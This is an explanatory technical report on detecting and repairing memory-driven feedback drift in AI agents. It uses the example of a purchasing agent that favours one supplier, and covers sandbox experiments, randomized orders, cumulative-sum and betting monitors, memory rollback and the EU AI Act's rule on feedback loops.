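Robotics researchers have also used swapped memories as a control. *SReWAM* (2026) tested a robot's control model on 971 matched episodes with its real memory, a cleared memory, and the memory of a different attempt at the same task. The real memory gave the highest success rate in all four groups of tasks. The largest gap between real and swapped memory in any group was 79.0% versus 74.2%. *SReWAM* calls this evidence exploratory and doesn't establish that the differences are statistically significant.

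A changed action after a memory swap isn't enough to show that a robot uses its memory, according to *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026). The swap itself may disturb the robot, and a memory's effect may appear only later in the task. The researchers also damaged a robot's memory and then restored it. The robot succeeded in 6 of 36 attempts with the damaged memory, 20 after the repair, and 26 with the memory intact. Restoring one small component worked as well as rebuilding everything. The company could similarly return June's episodes to an empty store a few at a time and see when the 6 points reappear.

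Past decisions can still influence an agent with an empty memory store, through retraining or the company's list of preferred suppliers. An agent should choose differently once it has learned something useful, so an effect of memory is not always a fault. The test therefore uses tied offers, where the evidence supports an even split.

### Planting a skew in copies of the agent

The tests so far measure how much the agent's choices have changed, but not whether they will keep changing, which depends on the loop gain. To estimate it, the company makes 80 copies of June's agent, all with the same memory store, and runs them in a sandbox, a closed test environment where orders go to simulated suppliers.

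Each round has 100 tied paper orders. In round 0, a program overrides some choices so that 40 of the copies send 68% of their orders to Alder, while the other 40 send 58%. After that, every copy chooses freely and stores its episodes as usual. Without random variation, the results might look like this:

| Round | Alder's share with planted skew | Alder's share without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0% | 58.0% | 10.0 points |
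| 1 | 65.5% | 58.0% | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 63.6% | 58.0% | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 62.2% | 58.0% | 4.2 points |

Each gap is 0.75 times the previous one, so the loop gain is 0.75. Subtracting one group from the other removes the fresh skew *d*, which is the same in both. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' present skews, then:

next gap = (*d* + *gs*₁) − (*d* + *gs*₂) = *g*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

The catalogue adds 2 points of skew per round. With a gain of 0.75, the skew settles at 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8 points. The agent's skew is already 8 points, so it has probably stopped drifting. If the company now shuffled the catalogue, the skew would gradually disappear.

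Real results would be noisier. With 4,000 orders per group, the gap after one round has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which gives the gain a standard error of about 0.11. Gains of 0.64 and 0.86 would both fit the data, and they imply settled skews of 5.6 and 14 points. The experiment would therefore be fairly good evidence against a runaway but would estimate the settled skew poorly. With only one copy in each group, the gain's standard error would be about 0.7, too large for the result to be useful.

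Even these margins of error are probably too small, because each copy reads its own earlier orders and the copies drift apart by chance. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, eight runs began with the same agent, and the variation between them grew over the rounds until independent runs of one method differed by as much as the published differences between methods. *SEAR* reports two runs with the same setup that finished 20.9 points apart. The company should calculate its margin of error from the spread between copies, not from the total number of orders.

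The company decides at random which copies receive the planted skew, so task difficulty can't explain the gap. This is an advantage over estimating the gain from a log, as Asadolahi and colleagues did for their database agent.

Shimao and colleagues tested the effect of a smaller change, harmless differences in wording. They prepared 20 versions of each of 12 policy scenarios, including ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes, and had committees discuss them for 20 rounds. Although the computer was set up so that identical inputs always gave identical outputs, the committees' preferences still moved apart, and they often reached different recommendations.

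The researchers also measured how fast a committee's repeated runs of the same scenario diverged on commercial services. In one scenario, the distance between runs grew by about 2% per round with five copies of one model and about 10% with a mix of models. This growth is consistent with a gain slightly above 1, but also with no amplification, because these services add fresh randomness every round, which could separate the runs by itself. Showing the agents 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the growth in all four scenarios tested.

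The company also has to choose carefully what it measures, because a planted skew can seem to vanish when it has only moved somewhere that nobody is measuring. In the simulator with the 63 crashes, Wang made two identical copies of one state and disturbed one of them. Disturbing how skills ran had no effect on the measured responses in any of six trials, while disturbing retrieval affected the whole library within one round.

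The sandbox can distort the estimated gain. The estimate may be too high if the simulated suppliers never deliver late, because outcomes then can't correct a bad preference. It may be too low if extra orders can't make the simulated Alder faster. The gain can also depend on the size of the skew, so the company should plant skews of several sizes, in both directions.

### Measuring feedback in a live system

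Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a related method for systems that are already in use. The operator adds a small random number to each score the system gives, then checks whether the next score for the same item moves with it. Feedback is the only way the random number could influence the next score, so the method can detect a loop even if nobody knows its route. In the simplest case, the slope of the relationship is the loop gain, and its standard error is:

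natural variation in scores / (added variation × √number of scores)

Suppose an agent rates suppliers from 0 to 100, and the ratings naturally vary by about 10 points. If the company adds noise of 1 point, it needs 10,000 ratings for a standard error of 0.1. With noise of 2 points, it needs only 2,500. If earlier ratings partly predict the next ones, it needs fewer, because only the unpredictable variation adds to the standard error.

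*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that more noise makes the feedback easier to measure but the live predictions worse. Wager and colleagues tried the method on logs from a search engine's classifier, with simulated feedback added. It recovered the approximate shape of that feedback, but the trial couldn't show whether the live system had a feedback loop of its own.

### Random orders with measured outcomes

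None of these tests can show how Birch would have delivered the orders it never received. The company can find that out only by sending Birch similar orders.

Suppose the agent rejects Birch for 1,000 real orders. A program outside the agent picks 50 of them at random and sends them to Birch anyway. The warehouse records when the boxes arrive, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's self-grade. Of the 50 orders, 45 arrive on time:

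estimated success rate = 45/50 = 90%

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1/50) ≈ 4.2 points

Birch would probably have delivered about 900 of the 1,000 orders on time. A 95% confidence interval for its on-time rate is about 79% to 96%.

Alder delivers 93% of the other 950 orders on time. The two groups are comparable because the orders sent to Birch were chosen at random. The 3-point difference is smaller than its standard error, so the company has no good evidence that Alder is better, but it can't rule out a real difference of several points. It would need to send Birch about 400 random orders to reduce the standard error for Birch to 1.5 points.

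The test can mislead if people treat the random orders differently, for instance if Birch learns that it is on trial. Birch might also handle 50 orders well but struggle with 1,000. The agent will normally store the 50 episodes, which changes its later choices. This can be useful, since exploration also helps correct selective feedback, but the company should mark these episodes so that nobody mistakes them for the agent's own decisions.

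### Weighting by the chance of each choice

A late delivery does more harm when an order is urgent, so the company may prefer to randomize fewer urgent orders. Suppose the agent rejects Birch for 5,000 orders, half of them urgent. The program sends Birch 2% of the urgent orders and 10% of the ordinary ones:

| Type of order | Rejected by the agent | Sent to Birch at random | Arrived on time |
|---|---|---|---|
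| Urgent | 2,500 | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Ordinary | 2,500 | 250 | 240 (96%) |

Altogether, 280 of the 300 random orders arrived on time, or 93%. This is too optimistic, because ordinary orders make up most of the sample but only half of the rejected orders. The solution is to divide each result by the chance that the order had of going to Birch. An urgent order had a chance of 1 in 50, so it counts 50 times. An ordinary order had a chance of 1 in 10, so it counts ten times:

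(40 × 50 + 240 × 10)/5,000 = 4,400/5,000 = 88%

This is inverse-probability weighting, the method that also corrects police records for how often officers visit an area. In general, with an outcome of 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one:

estimate = sum of (outcome/probability of choosing Birch) / number of cases

The sum covers only the orders that went to Birch, but the number of cases includes all 5,000. The estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, almost all of it due to the 50 urgent orders. If an order had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to Birch, it would count 1,000 times, and a single late delivery could change the result a lot. If some type of order had no chance of going to Birch, the method couldn't estimate how Birch would have handled it.

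The company has to use the actual probability of each choice, recorded when the agent made it. An agent that reports 70% confidence in Alder won't necessarily choose Alder 70% of the time. The company can avoid this problem by having an outside program override a fixed share of the agent's choices, because it then knows the chance of each override without knowing how the model made its choice.

### What random decisions cost, and whom

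Random orders cost almost nothing when suppliers are equally good, but random loan approvals can be expensive. Suppose a bank approves 50 randomly chosen applicants whom its agent had rejected, and 45 of them repay. If each repaid loan earns $400 and each default costs $5,000, the bank gains $18,000 and loses $25,000, so the test costs $7,000, an average of $140 per loan. A 90% repayment rate therefore doesn't prove that the rejections were wrong.

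Random decisions can also harm people who never agreed to an experiment. A randomly approved applicant gets an opportunity, but may end up with a debt they can't repay. Randomly refusing someone who qualifies is harder to justify, and the bank would learn little from it because a refused applicant produces no repayment record. The bank can therefore limit random decisions to approvals, at least when it is checking the agent's rejections.

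Some cases are too dangerous to randomize. The people running the test should exclude them before the draw, because cancelling a random decision afterward makes the recorded probabilities wrong. The results provide no evidence about the excluded cases. A bank should also set a limit on its losses, check that the law allows the test, and tell applicants that some decisions are partly random.

### What the log must hold

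To run these tests and interpret the results, a company needs a detailed log. For each decision, it should record:

- the request, the available options and the order in which the agent saw them
- every retrieved item, with its rank and its exact text at the time
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools, retrieval program and memory store
- the agent's own choice, the final choice after any override, and the probability of that final choice
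- the origin of each memory, including who or what wrote it, which episodes it came from, and whether a test or random decision influenced it
- the outcome, who measured it and when

Researchers can reconstruct what an agent saw if they keep exact version and retrieval records. Asadolahi and colleagues used fixed, dated versions of their models and saved the details of every episode. When they later repeated the search of the memory store, it returned the same four episodes as before for each of the 1,533 questions they checked. They could then study what the agent would have retrieved under other settings, without paying for new model calls.

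Knowing where a memory came from helps people trace a bad rule. In the records that Wang and colleagues describe, each episode keeps the identifiers of the rules the agent retrieved, even after someone deletes those rules. People can use these identifiers to find later rules based on the affected episodes. The identifiers don't prove that the old rule influenced the later ones, because an agent can retrieve a rule and ignore it.

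Logs can easily omit the probability of each choice. After a warm-up period, Wang and colleagues' agent picked at random among its four methods of using old episodes 10% of the time. Its preferred method therefore had a 92.5% chance of selection, and each of the others had 2.5%. The log of these choices has seven fields, including the method and the result, but not the probability. Using the probabilities to weight the results would require working out which method the agent preferred at each step.

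## Telling real drift from noise, and repairing it

If the company tests its purchasing agent every week, the results will vary slightly even when the agent hasn't changed. This noise can easily hide a real drift of 2 points, so the company has to decide how many cases to test and how large a change should raise an alarm.

### Why a small skew escapes notice

Suppose the company wants to distinguish an agent that picks Alder 52% of the time from one that picks it 50% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which are the usual error rates. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group then needs about this many cases:

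*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*n* = 7.85 × (0.2496 + 0.25) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

At 100 paper orders a week, each group would take almost two years to collect. Halving the difference quadruples the number of cases needed, so larger changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 52% to 58% takes only about 1,100 cases per group.

Matched pairs can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the company gives each request to the agent twice, once with its full memory and once with a neutral one, and the two answers differ in 10% of pairs. In 6% of pairs, the agent picks Alder only with the full memory, and in 4% only with the neutral one, so memory adds 2 percentage points to Alder's share. Pairs with identical answers add no noise, so the company needs about 7.85 × 0.10/0.02², or 1,960 pairs, which takes 3,920 runs instead of 19,600.

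The reduction depends on how consistently the agent chooses. If it effectively picks at random whenever two offers tie, half the pairs will differ by chance and the company will need 9,800 pairs after all.

### Adding up small gaps

A cumulative-sum chart combines evidence from many weeks. Suppose the company runs 625 test requests every week and subtracts January's share for Alder from the new share. The result is the excess gap, which chance typically moves by about 2 points. The chart then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

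new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + excess gap − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the chart should detect, so a chart for 2-point shifts has an allowance of 1. With a limit of 8, seven weeks might look like this:

| Week | Excess gap | Gap minus allowance | Running total |
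|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

The total passes 8 in week seven and triggers an alarm. A rule that requires a single gap above 6 never triggers one, because no gap is larger than 4.

A lower limit detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms for a limit of five standard deviations, which is 10 points here. With the other standard values, the choice looks like this:

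| Alarm rule | Average weeks to a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Running total above 8 | 168 | 8 |
| Running total above 10 | 465 | 10 |
| One gap above 6 | 370 | 44 |

These figures are for charts that watch for shifts in both directions, and they assume that the baseline is exact. If January's share was 1 point too low, the chart with a limit of 10 would raise a false alarm after about 38 weeks on average instead of 465. The company should therefore test many more cases for the baseline than it does in a normal week.

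### Baselines that move

An adaptive window can detect drift without a fixed baseline. The window is a list of recent results, which a program splits at many points, comparing the older part with the newer part each time. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the program reports a change and discards the older results. The window therefore grows while the agent is stable and shrinks after a change. However, the program then compares new results only with the drifted behavior, so the company should also keep January's results as a fixed baseline.

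*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how a bad baseline can make a monitor ineffective. The conversations meant to represent normal behavior were getting worse from the first turn. In most setups, no alarm threshold for one quality measure kept false alarms to 5%. Monitoring the other measures caught at most 11% of drifts within 33 turns. An adaptive window never raised an alarm, but its code omitted part of the formula, so this result is weak evidence about the method.

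The purchasing agent's first month with a memory would be a poor baseline for the same reason. A copy of the agent with an empty or neutral store is better, because the agent's past orders can't affect it through memory.

### Checking without waiting

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if it is run once, at a time chosen in advance. If the company runs a fresh test every week and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm within 14 weeks is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

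Tests based on betting solve this problem. Suppose the company starts with an imaginary $1. Before each tied test request, it bets 16% of its current total that the agent will pick Alder. The total grows by 16% if the agent picks Alder and shrinks by 16% if it picks Birch. If the agent has no preference, these bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. If the agent picks Alder 58% of the time, the total typically reaches $20 after about 230 requests. If it picks Alder 52% of the time, that takes about 3,700 requests, even with the best stake for that rate, which is 4%.

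Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared three tests on the scores of a language model that judges other systems' answers. On data without drift, a conventional test repeated at every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, a test related to the cumulative-sum chart in 8%, and a betting test in 3%. The betting test detected 97% of subtle real changes, while the cumulative-sum test detected only 8%. On a second dataset, the betting test detected 83% and the cumulative-sum test 40%.

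### Other reasons for a changed share

An alarm shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause, which may be a shift in the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent always picks Alder for 50% of ordinary orders and 70% of urgent ones. If urgent orders rise from 10% of the total in January to 40% in June, Alder's overall share rises from 52% to 58%. Recalculating June's share with January's mix brings it back to 52%.

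Overall figures can also hide a real change. Li found that when quality fell in only one topic, separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor that pooled all the topics never did. The company should therefore track urgent and ordinary orders separately, with a stricter threshold for raising an alarm on each chart so that the extra charts don't add false alarms.

A new model version may read the same memories differently. Suppose the company upgraded its model in April and tests both versions with both stores:

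| Model | Empty store | June's store |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 52% | 54% |
| New version | 52% | 58% |

With an empty store, the two versions look identical. June's memories add 2 points with the old version and 6 with the new one, so the upgrade tripled the effect of memory.

If a language model grades the agent, this judge may have changed instead of the agent. To check, Li keeps a fixed set of answers with human grades and has the judge regrade them regularly. The agent can't affect these answers, so a lasting change in their grades suggests that the judge has changed. With 200 such answers and frequent regrading, the method identified a real change in the judge's model version in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation. With only 50 answers and less frequent regrading, it wrongly attributed a larger,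 artificial change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor raised its alarm first.

Finally, the agent may have learned something true. The company can check by replacing the memories in a copy of the agent with the warehouse's delivery records for both suppliers. If the copy favors Alder just as strongly, the evidence may justify the change. If Alder's share falls back to 52%, the extra 6 points are drift. This test works only if Birch has received enough randomly assigned orders to have a meaningful record.

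The company also needs several independent runs whenever copies of the agent can end up in different states. If 20% of copies lock in to Birch, a single run has an 80% chance of missing this. The chance that every run misses it is still 11% with ten runs and falls to about 4% with fourteen.

### Published measures of drift

A company might prefer a ready-made score. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures in four groups:

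- consistency of responses (30% of the index)
- use of tools (25%)
- coordination between agents (25%)
- behavioral boundaries, such as answer length and how often people have to intervene (20%)

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. An alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

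Rath reports that drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and appeared after a median of 73 interactions. But these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and don't show how often real agents drift. The paper is also inconsistent about its threshold for drift, which is an index of 0.85 in one part of the results and 0.70 in another, and about its data, which the limitations section describes as coming from financial services companies.

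The index could also miss the purchasing agent's drift. Suppose the agent switches from an even split to buying only from Alder, and this affects only the tool settings measure, one of the three tool measures. Even if that measure fell from 1 to 0, the index would fall by only 0.25/3, to about 0.92. The index would also fall if an agent changed by learning to use its tools better. The list of measures is a useful guide to what to log, but the company should look at each measure separately.

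Other measures have a better empirical basis. *Stay Focused* analyzed real debates between language models on ten tasks and found drift from the original problem in 76% to 89% of debates on generative tasks, but only 7% to 21% of those on highly complex tasks. Eight experts read 170 of the drifting debates and most often attributed the drift to a lack of progress. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* ran 84,540 trials in which agents could take a reward immediately or keep waiting, and recorded when each agent first gave in. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* offers a score for long conversations that correlated with human ratings at above 0.82. All three measure change within a single conversation or task, so they can't show whether an agent's stored decisions affect its later tasks.

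### When self-improvement makes an agent worse

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that rewrites its own prompt. The system looked for three symptoms in 400 medical notes that clinicians had already labeled. In each of seven rounds, it classified 200 notes set aside for development, compared its answers with the labels, explained its errors and revised its prompt. If the new prompt did worse than the last, the system went back to the earlier one and tried a different revision. The researchers tested the prompts on the other 200 notes.

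They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. They also tested a "guiding agent" that told the system to try a new direction whenever its results stopped improving.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 in round 1 | F1 in round 7 | F1 with guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
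| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

In rounds 3 and 6, the system found no cases of brain fog, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Only about six of the 200 test notes mentioned brain fog, so always answering "no" would be right 97% of the time. The system kept overcorrecting, as changes meant to reduce false alarms made it too strict and changes meant to reduce missed cases then made it too lenient. It had accurate labels throughout, so even outside evidence can't stabilize a loop if there is too little of it.

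The most successful remedy was a "selector agent" that, after all seven rounds, picked the prompt with the best F1 score on the development notes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) concludes from this that developers should let an unstable process run and then choose the best result instead of trying to steer it.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. For all three symptoms, the selector picked the prompt from round 1, so it protected the system mainly by undoing the later rounds. Guidance clearly did harm with brain fog, but it matched the selector on shortness of breath. With six cases, finding or missing one changes the detection rate by about 17 points, so some of the swings were probably noise. The experiment supports keeping every version of an agent and checking rare cases separately from overall accuracy.

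### Repairing the agent

Once the company has confirmed drift, it should make the agent's memory read-only and pause any program that summarizes old sessions or retrains the model. The agent can keep working in this state. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises quarantining suspect records and saving their history before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Investigators can still read quarantined records, but the agent can't retrieve them.

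Next, the company restores an earlier store. If it has 26 weekly backups and the drift grew steadily, it can find the turning point by testing the middle backup, discarding the half that can't contain that point, and repeating. This takes about five tests.

Restoring the store from a backup reduces the skew only temporarily if the cause remains. In the earlier example with a loop gain of 0.75, the catalogue adds 2 points of skew per round and the skew settles at 8. If the backup brings it down to 2 points, the skew climbs to about 3.5, 4.6, 5.5 and 6.1 over the next four rounds. The company therefore has to shuffle the catalogue before it lets the agent write to the store again.

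Few agents make any of this easy. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 published works on persistent agents offered a way to roll back, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required.

### Removing what a bad record produced

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) notes that summaries, saved results and skills can remain in use after someone corrects or deletes their source. The company therefore has to trace these derived items, withdraw them, and rebuild the useful ones from sound records.

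Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, automated this process. Their program uses the agent's logs to follow links from a faulty memory to the claims, plans, actions and new memories that depended on it. It spares a claim or plan if at least one unaffected source supports it, then reruns the steps needed to correct the final answer. The researchers planted faults in 150 shopping, travel and customer support tasks, and told every method which memories were faulty. The last column below multiplies the share of answers corrected by the share of those that stayed correct when the agent tried the request again:

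| Repair | Answers corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Harmless memories kept | Corrected and stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 33% |
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 19% |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 68% |
| Trace the links, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 63% |
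| Trace the links, rerun almost every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 78% |

Tracing with selected steps corrected the most answers, but fewer of its corrections lasted than when a language model planned the repair. Rerunning almost everything gave the most lasting results but took 24 model calls per task instead of about 6. Many of the repeat failures involved outdated records that an earlier update should have removed.

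The experiment hardly tested the removal of descendants. Of 143 memories that might have inherited a fault, the program classified 141 as having independent support, and it quarantined none. The method also depends on complete logs, because the program can't follow a missing link.

The purchasing agent is harder to repair this way because its skew comes from hundreds of accurate orders from Alder, each with a valid price and delivery date, rather than from a single faulty record. Instead of deleting those orders, the company could set the retrieval program to fetch equal numbers of orders from each supplier. The company also has to correct its list of preferred suppliers by hand, since restoring the agent's memory can't undo changes elsewhere.

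### Restarting with better evidence

Before the agent starts writing to its memory store again, the company should add outside evidence, such as the warehouse's delivery times and the results of random orders from Birch. The company can also control what enters the store afterward. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes one system that accepts a memory update only if the new value appears in the evidence it cites, and another that holds new memories in a temporary area before making them permanent.

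The company then repeats its original tests. Suppose the repaired agent picks Alder in 50.5% of 2,500 tied cases. The 95% margin of error is about 2 points, so the true share could be between 48.5% and 52.5%. The 6-point drift is gone, but a skew of 2 points might remain. Because faults can return, the company should also run several copies in a sandbox for a few rounds, letting them write to their memories, and then restart the cumulative-sum chart from zero.

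### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act will make controlling feedback a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 applies this duty to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate the risk that a system's biased outputs will affect its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any remaining feedback loops with appropriate measures. The article does not set a numerical limit or prescribe a test.

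This duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those in medical devices

The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, which lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses Annex III covers. A system already on the market before its date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

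The rule would probably cover a bank's loan-scoring agent but not an agent that buys printer paper. It is less clear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its memory changes but its model doesn't. Article 15 doesn't limit learning to changes in a model's weights, and a growing memory can create the kind of loop it describes, so a cautious developer would assume the duty applies.
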